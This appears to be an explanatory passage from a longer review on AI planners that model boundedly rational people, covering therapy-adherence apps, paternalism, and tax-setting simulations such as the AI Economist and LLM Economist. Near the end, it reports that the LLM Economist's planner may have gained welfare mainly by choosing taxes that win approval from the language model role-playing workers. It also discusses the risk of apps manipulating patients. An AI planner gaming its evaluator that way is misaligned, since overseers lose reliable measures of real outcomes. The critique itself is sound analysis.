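The planner in the Indian service modelled how often mothers started and stopped listening, but not why. In physical therapy, the reason matters. A patient with an injured shoulder may skip the exercises because they hurt, because recovery seems far away, or because the shoulder already works well enough. An app that gets the patient to picture a healed shoulder might help when recovery seems far away, but it would do little about the pain. A patient who is content with the shoulder may be better left alone.

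*Reinforcement Learning Interventions on Boundedly Rational Human Agents in Frictionful Tasks* (Nofshin, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) includes a model of such reasons in the planner's problem. Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI in which a program learns from experience which actions earn the most reward. The paper's framework, Behavior Model Reinforcement Learning (BMRL), treats the patient as a planner too, one who looks ahead and always picks the option that seems best, but who may care too little about the future or mind the effort too much. The app can briefly change either tendency, and it has to choose when.

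### The patient's own plan

A Markov decision process is a standard way to describe someone making a series of choices. It lists the situations the person can be in (the states), the actions open to them, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and the reward for each step. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, not on how the person got there. The process also includes a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The person values a reward t steps away at γ^t times its full amount, so a reward of 10 three steps away counts as 1.25 today at γ = 0.5 and as 5.12 at γ = 0.8.

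The simplest patient model in BMRL is a chainworld, a line of states that runs from no progress to full recovery. At each step the patient exercises or skips. Exercising takes effort, represented by the burden b (a negative number), and moves the patient one state closer to the goal with probability p. Skipping takes no effort, but the patient may slip back a state or drop out. The model gives dropping out its own value, since quitting can be a relief.

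The model assumes that the patient knows all of its parameters and chooses the best plan under them. The patient's choices have no random noise, unlike in quantal response models, so any bounded rationality is in the parameter values. Nofshin and colleagues call the parameters "maladapted" when even the best plan under them never reaches the patient's stated goal.

With k steps to go and a goal worth G, the value of pursuing the goal to the end is

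V(k) = G · D^k + b · (1 − D^k) / (1 − γ), where D = γp / (1 − γ(1 − p)).

D is the discount for one step of progress, allowing for sessions that bring none. If every session brings progress (p = 1), D equals γ. The first term is the value of the goal, discounted for the time it takes to reach it, and the second adds up the effort along the way.

Ana, an imaginary patient, is three steps from a goal worth 10. Each step has a burden of −1 and is certain to move her forward. Giving up is worth 0. With a γ of 0.5, pursuing the goal is worth 1.25 − 1.75 = −0.5 to her, so she quits. She continues if the app raises her γ to 0.8, which makes the value 5.12 − 2.44 = 2.68, or if it halves her burden instead, which makes the value 1.25 − 0.875 = 0.375.

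| Steps to go | No help | γ raised to 0.8 | Burden halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −1.63 | −0.08 | −0.66 |
| 4 | −1.25 | 1.14 | −0.31 |
| 3 | −0.50 | 2.68 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 4.60 | 1.75 |
| 1 | 4.00 | 7.00 | 4.50 |

With five steps to go, neither change alone is enough to keep her going. Both together would be enough (the value would be 1.60), but the app can make only one at a time. With four steps to go, she needs the higher γ. With three, either change is enough, and with two or fewer, she continues without help.

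Nofshin and colleagues suggest raising γ with "episodic future thinking", a guided exercise in which people imagine a future event as if it were happening now. An app could offset the burden with a badge, an encouraging message or cash. Nofshin and colleagues assume that each intervention's effect wears off by the next step, but that the patient plans as if it will last. The second assumption is plausible for γ, because a person in a patient mood sees the whole future differently, but less plausible for the burden. If Ana knew that the easier session was for today only, continuing would be worth −0.5 + 0.5 × 1.00 = 0 to her, so she would be undecided. Lucas's tax credit raised the same question of how long people expect an offer to last.

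### When a crude model is good enough

The app has its own decision process. In the simulations, it earned 1 point when the patient reached the goal and lost 50 when the patient dropped out. It also lost 1 point for each step with an intervention and 0.5 for each step without one. The app isn't given the patient's γ, burden or other parameters, so it draws many candidate sets at random, keeps the set that best explains the patient's behaviour so far, and plans using that set.

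Nofshin and colleagues prove that the app's best plan for any chainworld patient has three windows, as in Ana's table. The app does nothing while the patient is far from the goal, because no intervention would work. It intervenes when the patient is closer, then does nothing near the goal, because the patient needs no help. Either inactive window can be empty. Patients with the same γ can need very different plans. For one simulated patient with γ = 0.1 and a burden of −2, the app intervened only at the last step before the goal. For another with the same γ and a burden of −0.3, it intervened at every step except the last.

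If interventions carry a large penalty, the app may not intervene even where doing so would work. Nofshin and colleagues describe this as waiting until the patient is closer to the goal. But a chainworld patient who is skipping never gets closer, so in practice the app never intervenes for that patient.

Real patients are more complicated than a chainworld, so the framework uses "AI equivalence". Two models of a patient are equivalent if they lead the app to the same best action in every state, even if they differ in the patient's rewards or predicted behaviour. The second main theorem is that any model, however complicated, has an equivalent chainworld if its best plan has three windows. Nofshin and colleagues show that this covers patients whose motivation rises as the goal gets closer, patients whose progress has several dimensions that can be reduced to one distance, and patients who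 may drop out abruptly for any of several reasons, such as a new injury.

The theorem guarantees that a suitable chainworld exists, but the app still has to find it. Suppose a patient exercises willingly at first, slumps in the middle and recovers near the end. The best plan is to intervene only in the middle, and some chainworld leads to the same plan. But the patient in that chainworld would refuse to exercise at the start, so an app that picks the chainworld closest to the observed behaviour would be unlikely to choose it.

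Discounting is a case where a wrong model did well. With a constant discount factor γ, people never change their minds merely because time has passed. But human behaviour often fits a hyperbolic curve better, as *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) points out. On that curve, the value of a reward t steps away is divided by 1 + kt. Suppose that k = 1 and a session takes 3 units of effort and brings a benefit of 5 the next day. Ten days beforehand, the session is worth −3/11 + 5/12 = 0.14, so the patient plans to do it. On the day, it is worth −3 + 5/2 = −0.5, so the patient skips it.

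Moore, Nofshin and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions*, tested what happens when the app ignores this by simulating people who discount hyperbolically. According to the summary in Nofshin's *Human Models for Planning Behavioral Interventions with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an app that assumed a constant γ still learned better interventions than one that used a hyperbolic model. The hyperbolic model is too hard to solve exactly, so the app had to approximate it, and the approximation did more harm than assuming the wrong discount curve.

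### Simulated patients and real ones

Nofshin and colleagues tested BMRL on 200 simulated people per experiment, with γ from 0.01 to 0.99 and goals worth 5 to 15. They compared it with alternatives that included standard learning methods with no model of the person and an app that always used the same intervention. When the simulated people fit the chainworld model, BMRL came close to the best possible plan faster than any other method tested. One standard method needed at least 100 episodes to do better than choosing at random.

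They then broke the model's assumptions one at a time. The table gives the app's average reward in the sixth episode for four of the twelve tests. Numbers closer to zero are better, and the rival shown is the best of five.

| What the chainworld got wrong | Small error: BMRL | Small error: best rival | Large error: BMRL | Large error: best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ varies from step to step | −7.8 | −15.8 | −20.7 | −21.2 |
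| Burden varies from step to step | −14.5 | −14.4 | −36.0 | −33.4 |
| People choose with some noise | −7.2 | −16.0 | −24.3 | −23.4 |
| App misjudges distance to the goal | −21.2 | −15.6 | −35.8 | −24.5 |

BMRL had the best average in ten of the twelve tests when the error was small (nine according to the paper's text) and in seven when it was large. This is a respectable result for such a simple model, because comparing it with the best of five rivals, chosen after the results are known, favours the rivals.

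Nofshin and colleagues' conclusion that measuring burden well is particularly important is harder to interpret, because the "small" error they tested was large relative to the burdens. The burdens lay between −1 and −0.2, and the error moved them by up to 0.5 in either direction. The same error hardly matters for a goal worth 10. In the noise test, simulated patients followed quantal response with λ = 20 and then λ = 5, and BMRL's lead had disappeared at λ = 5. The players in the airport game had a λ below 1, with rewards of up to 10 points. The two scales aren't strictly comparable, but real patients could well be noisier than any of the simulated ones.

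An episode also lasts until the person reaches the goal or drops out, so by the sixth episode the app has already recorded the same person finishing or quitting five times. That might suit a series of weekly targets, but not a patient who quits therapy once and deletes the app. The results also exclude everyone who could not have reached the goal even with the best possible plan, so they don't show what share of patients an app could help.

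No published study has tested BMRL on physical therapy patients. In October 2025 Nofshin said that a first study with real users was still under way, on language learning, where volunteers are easier to recruit. Nofshin's publication list from late 2025 includes no patient trial. Other research offers some evidence that models of choice can help to steer real people. *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein, 2025) describes a competition in which academic teams tried to shape people's choices, to test whether mathematical models would do it better than general psychological principles. *Beyond intuition*, Hebrew University's summary of the study, reports that well-calibrated models shaped choices with surprising accuracy. This is only weak evidence that a model could keep someone exercising for three months, because the choices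 were made in an experiment.

Patients may also get used to the app. In BMRL, the tenth badge works as well as the first, although Nofshin and colleagues acknowledge that repeated digital prompts are known to lose their effect. The model of the Indian mothers also left out this decline, and adding impatience and effort to the modelling has not corrected the omission.

### Impatience, pain or a different goal

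Ben and Carla are two more imaginary patients. Ben is more willing than Ana to wait for a reward, but his exercises hurt. Carla finds the exercises no harder than Ana does, but she only wants to be able to lift a kettle, so full recovery is worth 4 to her instead of 10. For all three, progress is certain and giving up is worth 0.

| | γ | Burden | Goal | Value, 4 steps to go | 3 steps | 2 steps |
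|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.5 | −1 | 10 | −1.25 | −0.50 | 1.00 |
| Ben | 0.8 | −2.5 | 10 | −3.28 | −0.98 | 1.90 |
| Carla | 0.8 | −1 | 4 | −1.31 | −0.39 | 0.76 |

All three skip exercise when they have three or more steps to go and do it when they have two or fewer. An app that records only their attendance cannot tell them apart, however much data it collects. This is the problem of identifiability, in which several sets of motives can produce the same behaviour and we cannot tell from the data which set is the true one. Nofshin gives a similar example, in which an impatient person and a person who sees little reward in the goal both avoid it.

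Even with plenty of data, an analyst can't infer anything useful about a person's motives from behaviour alone without assuming something about how the person plans. Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021) start from this established "no free lunch" result in *Inverse Decision Modeling*. In most earlier work, researchers assumed that people plan perfectly and then inferred their goals. Jarrett and colleagues let the analyst choose which quantities to fix and which to infer.

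The estimate of γ can depend on the values the analyst fixes for the goal and the burden. Suppose the app fixes the goal at 10 and the burden at −1. The attendance record then implies a γ between 0.37 and 0.58. If the app fixes the burden at −2.5 instead, the same record implies a γ between 0.64 and 0.87. The two ranges don't overlap, so an app that underestimates the pain will overestimate the patient's impatience. Allowing for hyperbolic discounting doesn't remove the problem. Skalse and Abate study it for people who don't discount by a constant factor in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting*.

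Apparent impatience may be a reasonable response to uncertainty rather than a bias. One common explanation of hyperbolic discounting is that people allow for an unknown risk that the reward will never arrive. A patient who doubts that the shoulder will heal has a reason to give less weight to that outcome. *Modeling Mobile Health Users as Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), a forerunner of BMRL, included simulated users who misjudged their chances of making progress, some of whom believed a 60% chance was only 10%. *Discovering User Types* (2023) links this kind of confidence to self-efficacy, a person's belief in their own ability to do a task. BMRL leaves it out by assuming that patients know the true odds. If Ana believed that only half her sessions helped, continuing with three steps to go would be worth −1.56 to her. Neither raising her γ to 0.8 nor halving her burden would be enough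 to keep her going, but telling her that the exercises are working might be.

AI equivalence partly answers this, because the app needs to find the right intervention, not the right diagnosis. With three steps to go, either a higher γ or half the burden would get Ana, Ben and Carla all to continue, so the app doesn't need to tell them apart. With four steps to go, it does need to, because halving the burden works for Ben and Carla but not for Ana. The app can try halving the burden, and if the patient still skips, the patient is more likely to be Ana. More generally, Nofshin points out that observing someone in several environments can distinguish motives that look alike in one.

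Even this cannot distinguish Ben from Carla. Ben's burden and goal are both 2.5 times Carla's, so the two weigh every choice in the same proportions. A cash payment might distinguish them if a pound meant the same to both, but it would be easier to ask them whether the therapy hurts.

Other researchers have tried to infer limits on thinking along with goals. The model by Jacob and colleagues estimates how many steps ahead a person looks, and its estimates for chess players rose with their skill. In chess, though, the analyst can safely assume that everyone wants to win, so only the limits are left to infer. Such estimates could be useful for giving help. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026), which also uses chess, chooses interventions according to how the person is likely to play afterwards, whereas earlier methods assumed perfect play from then on. This matters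 for Ana because help with four steps to go is wasted on her unless the app helps again with three steps to go.

Patients may also skip a session because they forgot it. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, model people who act sensibly on faulty memories. A simulated walker sees an object and must remember it to choose the matching arm of a T-shaped maze, but the memory decays on the way. The program keeps many guesses about how fast the walker forgets and, for each guess, several versions of what the walker may now believe. After every move, it gives more weight to the guesses that made the move likely. It recovered the true rate of forgetting from fewer than 100 steps, and an assistant could use this rate to decide whether the walker needed a small reminder or direct advice. But Zhu and colleagues gave the program the layout of the maze and the form of the forgetting,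 so it only had to estimate the rate. The test does not show that the program could distinguish forgetting from reluctance, as a therapy app would need to.

A more cautious approach, in line with robust optimisation, is for a therapy app to prefer interventions that work under every explanation it hasn't ruled out, instead of looking for the one true explanation. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) takes a similar approach to AI agents. It examines which actions remain possible given everything an observer doesn't know about the agent's beliefs about the world.

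### What the patient really wants

BMRL defines a patient's parameters as maladapted whenever they keep the patient from the stated goal. By that definition, every decision to quit is a defect, even a sensible one. With three steps to go, finishing is worth −0.39 to Carla, so she would rather stop. If the app raises her γ to nearly 1, she will finish, which counts as a success for the app. This makes her worse off if her usual γ of 0.8 reflects what she really wants, but better off by 4 − 3 = 1 if she ought to count every day equally. We cannot tell from her attendance record which is right.

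Nofshin and colleagues accept that manipulation is the main ethical danger. They say that BMRL should be used only for people who already have a long-term goal, and that the app must not change that goal. These are good rules, but they rely on the goal the patient gave at the start, and Carla may have changed her mind since she ticked "full recovery" on the first day.

Economists call it paternalism when a planner overrides or steers people's choices for their own good. Manski and Sheshinski (2023), in *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality*, work out what a planner has to know for this to raise welfare. People differ in what they want, and they make mistakes. The average welfare lost under a policy, compared with everyone choosing perfectly, is

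the average over people of Σ [u* − u(i)] · P(i),

where u* is what the person would get from their best option, u(i) is what they get from option i, and P(i) is the probability that they choose it. Each mistake counts by its frequency times its cost. Manski and Sheshinski complain that behavioural economists have done far more to document mistakes than to measure what the mistakes cost.

Suppose a clinic could require patients to finish their therapy, say as a condition of further treatment. Finishing is worth 4 to 70% of patients and −4 to the other 30%, and stopping is worth 0. Requiring everyone to finish gives an average value of 1.6 per patient. If patients decide for themselves and each chooses correctly with probability a, the average is 4a − 1.2, so free choice is better when a exceeds 70%. If finishing is instead worth −8 to the 30%, because it aggravates an injury, the requirement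 gives an average of only 0.4, and free choice is better when a exceeds about 54%. A clinic that knew exactly how often patients choose badly could therefore still pick the wrong policy if it misjudged how much finishing harms some of them.

Ordinary trial data are not enough to determine whether letting patients choose between two treatments works better than giving everyone the one with the higher success rate. Suppose trials show that one treatment works for 60% of patients and another for 50%. If patients choose between them, the share of successes could be anything from 10% to 100%, depending on how many patients would benefit from both and how well people choose.

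Manski and Sheshinski also show that planners can't rely on a simple rule such as offering more options to more rational people. Suppose a clinic has two specialised programmes and a compromise between them. For 95% of patients, the benefit is 1 from the specialised programme that suits them, −1 from the other and 0.6 from the compromise, and each specialised programme suits half of this group. The remaining 5% get 1 from the compromise and 0 from the other two. Patients follow quantal response, where a higher λ means they are better at choosing. At λ = 0.3, the clinic does best to put everyone on the compromise. At λ = 1, it should offer only the two specialised programmes, because the compromise would draw too many patients away from the specialised programme that suits them. At λ = 5, it should offer all three.

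Patients also know things that the planner doesn't, such as how much the shoulder hurts today, which favours leaving the choice to them. Their choice can be right even if the beliefs behind it are inaccurate. Manski and Sheshinski give the example of an American guideline that recommends more than routine checks for women whose risk of breast cancer over five years is above 1.7%. A doctor who estimates a true risk of 3% as 10% still makes the right decision, because both figures are above the threshold. Estimating a risk of 1.8% as 1.6% leads to the wrong decision, but the mistake does little harm when the true risk is so close to the threshold.

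Manski and Sheshinski mainly analyse compulsion, and leave nudges aside because the effect of a nudge depends too much on context. A BMRL app doesn't compel anyone. A patient who is sure about quitting can quit, so the app's mistakes do less harm. This also fits a 2003 proposal by Camerer and colleagues, which Manski and Sheshinski cite, for policies that greatly help people who make errors and do little or no harm to everyone else. Asking a patient to spend two minutes imagining a healed shoulder would meet that standard, even for Carla, but prompting her until she gave in would not.

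Restricting people's choices can help when the planner knows what they want. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) reports an experiment in which 1,600 people recruited online played a game about fighting wildfires, and an AI system could limit the actions open to a player. With roughly the right amount of narrowing, players with the system scored significantly higher on average than either people or the AI alone. The researchers could find that amount by experiment because the game has a score. Physical therapy has no agreed score, so the app has to keep asking patients what they want and allow for answers that may change.

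## Setting income tax with simulated workers

Income tax, like physical therapy, has no agreed score for a planner to maximise. Higher taxes on high earners can pay for transfers to everyone else, but they also give people less reason to earn. A government has to decide how much it values equality compared with total income, and then predict how people will respond to each tax rate. Economists have usually reduced that prediction to one number. Since 2020, some researchers have tried simulating a population of workers instead.

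### The Saez formula

The elasticity of income, e, is the percentage by which income rises when the share people keep of an extra dollar rises by 1%. If the top tax rate goes from 50% to 51%, top earners keep 49 cents of each extra dollar instead of 50, a fall of 2%. With e = 0.2, their incomes fall by 0.4%.

In 2001 the economist Emmanuel Saez used the elasticity to derive the best marginal tax rate, meaning the rate on one more dollar, at any income z:

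τ(z) = (1 − G(z)) / (1 − G(z) + α(z) · e(z)).

G(z) is the average value the planner places on an extra dollar for people earning more than z, where a dollar of tax revenue has a value of 1. The term α(z) is large when many people earn about z and few earn more. A higher rate at z then discourages many people from earning more but collects extra tax from few.

Suppose the top rate applies to income above $200,000, and the people above that line earn $400,000 on average. Raising the rate from 50% to 51% would collect an extra $2,000 from each of them if nobody changed their behaviour. But their incomes fall by 0.4%, or $1,600, and the government loses half of that, so it gains $1,200 overall. Going from 80% to 81% cuts the share they keep by 5%, from 20 cents to 19. With the same starting incomes, they earn $4,000 less, and the government loses $3,200 to gain $2,000. The two effects balance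 at

τ = 1 / (1 + 2 × 0.2) = 71%,

where 2 is the value of α for these incomes. This assumes that the planner places no value on an extra dollar for a top earner. If the planner values it at a quarter of a dollar of revenue, the best rate is 65%.

To use the formula, economists need only an estimate of e, which they can look for in tax records, and not a theory of why people work. But the best top rate depends heavily on that estimate. With e = 0.5, it is 50% in the example.

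The government also partly controls the elasticity. Piketty, Saez and Stantcheva (2011), in *Optimal Taxation of Top Labor Incomes*, divide top earners' response to higher taxes into working less, avoiding tax and bargaining less hard over pay. They argue that only working less truly limits the top rate, and that a good tax system keeps avoidance small. If e is 0.4 and half of it is avoidance, closing the loopholes raises the best top rate in the example from 56% to 71%.

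### Workers who misread the tax

Farhi and Gabaix (2020), in *Optimal Taxation with Behavioral Agents*, extended the formula to people who make systematic mistakes. In one version, the marginal rate that people perceive is a mixture of the true rate, with weight m, and rates that apply to other incomes, with weight 1 − m. The best top rate in the example becomes

τ = 1 / (1 + 2 × 0.2 × [m + (1 − m) · A]),

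where A depends on the mistake. If people confuse their marginal rate with their average rate, A is 0.5. If they are influenced by the rates on incomes higher than their own, A is 3 with the values that Farhi and Gabaix chose.

| How people perceive their marginal rate | m | Best top rate |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 1 | 71% |
| Partly confused with their average rate | 0.6 | 76% |
| Partly influenced by rates on higher incomes | 0.6 | 58% |
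| More strongly influenced by rates on higher incomes | 0.4 | 53% |

A top earner's average tax rate includes the lower rates on the first part of their income, so it rises more slowly than the top rate. People who confuse the two respond less to a higher top rate, so the planner can set it higher. If people instead make the mistake of responding to a top rate they will never pay, a higher top rate discourages more people, so the planner should set it lower.

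Knowing that people misread taxes is therefore not enough for a planner. The economists Rees-Jones and Taubinsky estimated the 0.6 for the first mistake. Farhi and Gabaix knew of no estimates for the second, so the 58% and 53% are only illustrations.

Misperception can also change the best tax rate for low earners. In the standard model, the best marginal rate is never negative. But if people underestimate how much working now will raise their later pay, the best rate can be negative, which amounts to a wage subsidy. Farhi and Gabaix suggest this as a possible justification for the Earned Income Tax Credit, an American subsidy for low earners.

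The mistakes may change with the tax. Farhi and Gabaix's clearest example is a sales tax of which shoppers notice only a fraction m. Revenue grows in proportion to the tax, while the harm from distorted choices grows with the square of the tax that shoppers notice. The best small tax is therefore proportional to 1/m², so it is four times as high when shoppers notice half the tax as when they notice all of it. But in an experiment by Taubinsky and Rees-Jones, tripling the tax doubled average attention to it, from 25% to 50%. Allowing for this lowers the best tax by a factor of about 1.6. Farhi and Gabaix acknowledge that evidence on how biases change with policy is limited.

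### A tax-setter and workers who learn together

The Saez formula covers a single period and assumes that one worker's response to a tax does not affect other workers' incomes. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020) dropped both assumptions by simulating a small economy. Four workers move around a grid, collect wood and stone, trade with each other and build houses, which earn them coins. The least skilled worker gets about 11 coins for a house and the most skilled about 22. Every action takes effort. A worker's utility is the value of their coins minus their effort, and each extra coin adds a little less value than the one before.

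A game lasts 1,000 steps, divided into ten tax periods. At the start of each period the planner sets the rates for seven tax brackets, modelled on those in the United States. At the end it collects the tax and shares it equally. It can see incomes and trades, but not skill or effort. Its score is

equality × productivity,

where productivity is the total number of coins, and equality runs from 0, when one worker owns everything, to 1, when all own the same. If the four workers have 10, 20, 30 and 40 coins, equality is 0.67 and the score is 67. If a tax leaves them with 20 each, the score is 80, although the total has fallen by a fifth.

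The workers and the planner both learn by reinforcement learning. Training them together is unstable because each change in the tax changes how the workers should behave, and their new behaviour changes which tax is best. Zheng and colleagues first trained the workers without any tax, then introduced the planner and gradually raised the cap on its tax rates from 10% to 100%. They also rewarded the planner for varying its choices, so that it did not settle on a tax policy too early.

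The workers learned to specialise. Those with little skill gathered wood and stone to sell, and the most skilled bought these materials and built houses. The learned tax scored 16% higher than a tax from the Saez formula. Compared with no tax, it raised equality by 47% and lowered productivity by 11%.

The 16% lead overstates the planner's advantage, because the planner was trained to maximise this score and the Saez formula was not designed to. The formula needs a value for an extra dollar given to each person. Zheng and colleagues made that value inversely proportional to income, which tended to improve the score but did not target it directly. In a second paper with the same main title, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) used two objectives and gave the Saez formula whichever elasticity worked best for each. The learned tax beat the Saez tax on equality times productivity by 12% with four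 workers and 8.6% with ten. On a sum of utilities that gives more weight to poorer workers, it led by 8% and 2% with four and ten workers respectively. In an economy with a single period and no trade, the learned tax closely matched the Saez tax, which is good evidence that the method works where theory already gives the best tax.

The remaining lead seems to come largely from trade. When the tax rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins rose, the most skilled worker bought less wood and stone. The two least skilled workers then earned less, although their incomes were nowhere near that bracket. A standard regression put the elasticity of these workers' incomes at 0.87, but the Saez formula worked best with a value of about 3. In the top-rate example, raising the elasticity from 0.87 to 3 lowers the tax rate from 36% to 14%. So even with rational workers and plentiful data, the elasticity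 an economist measures can be the wrong one to use in the formula.

The simulated workers also learned to avoid tax by alternating between high and low incomes. Suppose the rate is 50% on the first 100 coins earned in a period and 20% on anything above that. A worker who earns 100 coins in each of two periods pays 100 in tax. One who earns 200 in the first and nothing in the second pays 50 + 20 = 70. Workers did this under the Saez tax and the learned tax, both of which had lower rates on some higher incomes, but not under the American schedule, where rates only rise with income. The learned tax kept its lead despite the avoidance.

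Such a simulation could help a government find tax loopholes before taxpayers do, which could be one of its more practical uses. But the simulated workers can only find loopholes that exist in their world, which has no accountants, companies or pension funds.

### Paid players in the same game

In the 2020 paper, Zheng and colleagues also tested the learned tax on people. They recruited Americans on Mechanical Turk and put them in groups of four. The groups played 125 five-minute games, in two batches, under no tax, the American schedule, the Saez tax and the learned tax, in random order. Players received $5 plus a bonus that depended on their utility, which came to an average of $11.26 for about half an hour. The game differed from the simulation in several ways.

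| | Simulated workers | Human players |
|---|---|---|
| Trade between workers | Yes | No |
| What takes effort | Every action | Building only |
| Effort to build a house | 10 units | 15 units |
| Where the top bracket starts | 510 coins | 170 coins |
| Learned tax | Can change every period | One fixed schedule |

Zheng and colleagues removed trading because none of the interfaces they tried was easy enough to use. They also divided the tax bracket limits by three, because people produced much less than the simulated workers and the upper brackets would otherwise have been almost empty. This adjustment was modest, but it used data from people, and a simulation that overstates output threefold could not forecast a government's revenue.

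The learned tax did about as well as the Saez tax on equality times productivity. It did significantly better than no tax, but not significantly better than the American schedule. It significantly outperformed all three on a second measure, which gives more weight to the utility of players with fewer coins.

The players never faced the tax that produced the 16% gain, so the first result does not confirm that gain. That tax could change its rates from period to period, but Zheng and colleagues chose a fixed schedule for the players. This schedule had performed about as well as the Saez tax in simulation, and it did so again with people. The match is encouraging, but results varied so much between games that there was no clear difference between the learned tax and the American schedule either. Removing trade had also removed one source of the learned tax's advantage, since in the simulation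 that tax led the best builder to buy more from the poorer workers.

The analysis of the first measure treated each player as separate evidence, even though the four players in a game share the same equality and productivity, so the lead over no tax looks more certain than it is. The second measure has a better test, which compared 17 fixed groups, but the measure itself can depend heavily on one person. If three players finish with 500 coins each and the fourth with 50, the fourth player's utility gets 77% of the weight. Each result also comes from only one of the two batches.

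Zheng and colleagues left out 14 of the 125 games because the players had produced fewer than 1,000 coins between them. They reasonably wanted to exclude games with lost connections or idle players. But productivity is half of the first measure, and this cutoff would also have excluded games in which a tax made players give up.

The test also made the tax hard to misread, because the screen showed players how many more houses they could profitably build in the current period. Zheng and colleagues added this display because it made the results less erratic. But it also did the calculation that Farhi and Gabaix's taxpayers get wrong, so the experiment provides little evidence about how a learned tax would work on people who have to interpret it themselves.

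Even with this help, some people blocked others from reaching wood and stone, or trapped them in corners. The rules allowed the simulated workers to block each other too, but they did not learn to do so in training. Zheng and colleagues attribute people's behaviour partly to the lack of trade, which meant that other players were only rivals and never suppliers. They also suspect that people expect to benefit from fencing off resources.

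### Language models as workers

*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaced the trained workers with a language model playing 100 people. The model is the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, which is small and has openly available weights. Each worker's prompt gives an age, an occupation and a view of taxes. One worker is a 32-year-old entrepreneur who works over 60 hours a week and feels that higher taxes punish success. Another is a 45-year-old teacher who regards taxes as a civic duty. The same model also plays the planner. Its weights never change. Instead, the program adds earlier choices and their results to each prompt, and the model uses them to pick the next working hours or tax rates.

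A worker's income is an hourly skill level multiplied by weekly hours, from 0 to 100. Karten and colleagues drew the skill levels from a curve fitted to American census data for 2023. The worker's utility is

value of income after tax − cost of the hours worked − φ if dissatisfied with the tax.

The language model role-plays the worker and classifies them as satisfied or dissatisfied. In one example, an entrepreneur wants to keep at least 65 cents of the next dollar earned and pay less than 25% of total income in tax. The entrepreneur keeps 68 cents and pays about 22%, so the model outputs "satisfied".

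Karten and colleagues call workers with this penalty boundedly rational, but the penalty only changes what workers want, without limiting their attention, information or ability to calculate. Someone who hates paying tax and works less because of it may be choosing perfectly well by their own aims. Language models, rather than a survey or an experiment, set the size of φ so that a tax one bracket away from what the worker wants halves the worker's utility.

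In this economy, the language model's tax raised welfare by 93% over the American schedule, and a tax labelled "Saez" raised it by 114%. Karten and colleagues claim in their abstract that the planner improves on Saez, but their experiments show the reverse. However, they produced this "Saez" tax by trying small changes to the language model's schedule and keeping the best, so it could hardly have done worse than that schedule. In a simpler test with three brackets and no dissatisfaction penalty, they applied the Saez formula itself, again starting from the language model's schedule, and the resulting tax also did better than the language model's.

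The gain of 93% may have little to do with work or income. If a penalty halves someone's utility, removing it raises that utility by 100%, even if hours and income stay the same. In the paper's example, a worker who began with the full penalty had almost none of it left by the last tax year. The planner may have succeeded mainly by finding tax rates that get approving responses from the language model when it plays a worker.

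The only human data behind these workers are the census figures. Karten and colleagues show that the fitted curve matches American incomes closely when everyone works 40 hours, so the simulated population starts out with realistic earnings. The choice of tax depends on how the simulated workers respond to a tax change, but the paper does not compare their responses with those of real people.

The prompts also include guidance on how workers should adjust their hours. If working less has lowered a worker's utility, the prompt includes this fact and an instruction to work more. Much of the workers' behaviour may therefore come from a trial-and-error optimisation procedure written into the prompts. When Karten and colleagues replaced Llama with the larger GPT-4o, the economy reached 98% of the maximum welfare instead of 90%. A stronger model may simply be better at optimising, which would be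 a drawback when simulating people who are not perfectly rational.

### Do workers who adapt escape the Lucas critique?

Zheng and colleagues state in their 2021 paper that the AI Economist "does not suffer from the Lucas critique", the warning that behaviour recorded under one policy may not carry over to another. They argue that the workers relearn how to behave as the tax changes, so the planner never relies on old behaviour.

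This is correct inside the simulation. It also improves on an analyst who treats incomes as fixed, and on a formula that treats the elasticity as fixed. But it applies to real taxpayers only if the simulated workers adapt as people do. The simulated workers' actions depend on the policy x, but the parameters θ are the same under every tax. The researchers chose these parameters, which set what the workers value, how much effort each action takes, what they can do and how they learn. The same paper says it models only rational behaviour.

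The available evidence suggests that real people adapt differently from the simulated workers, whose elasticity of 0.87 is more than four times the 0.2 that Farhi and Gabaix use for top earners. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since the first describes all the workers in a small game, but they would lead to very different taxes. Researchers could adjust the cost of effort until the simulated elasticity matched the real one, but they would then need the same estimate from tax records that the Saez formula requires.

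Real workers also have far less experience to learn from. The simulated workers and the planner trained together on 400 million samples of experience, while a person might file 45 tax returns in a lifetime. A tax that is best once everyone has adjusted to it may do badly in the years before then, and the government may change it again before people finish adjusting. People also respond to the taxes they expect in future, as in Lucas's example of a temporary tax credit. Simulated workers form these expectations by playing against the same planner many thousands of times.

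Karten and colleagues claim only that elections among their simulated workers reduce the problem by letting the tax rules evolve with the economy. In one run with three workers, two kept electing each other as planner, and the third ended up with about 25% less utility. Real politics may work this way too. However, changing the rules more often only increases the number of times a simulation has to predict people's responses correctly.

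Real data help only if they concern the behaviour in question. *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2021) fitted a version of the AI Economist to American data from the COVID-19 pandemic. Its agents are state governments that decide how strictly to limit public life, and the learned policies still worked when the simulation got some details wrong, such as the infection rate. This robustness protects against errors in the numbers, but not against people responding in ways the model leaves out. Trott and colleagues suggest using data on individuals to build models that imitate how people act and learn, which would address the weakness in the tax simulations more directly.

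*Position* (2026), which argues that machine learning researchers should help predict AI's effect on jobs, is more cautious about using language models as stand-ins for people. It says an advantage of simulated workers is that they can be placed in futures for which no data exist, but warns that they may reflect the quirks of the language model instead of the population. It describes a simulation of 8.4 million New Yorkers whose overall behaviour researchers checked against census and labour statistics. That check was much larger than the one Karten and colleagues made, but it covered only totals.

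A simulation can match a group's overall behaviour without accurately representing the individuals in it. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) compared language models with people in games about cooperation. The models reproduced the overall pattern of cooperation, but not how people differed from one another or how their choices depended on circumstances. The paper concludes that such simulations cannot currently replace experiments on people.

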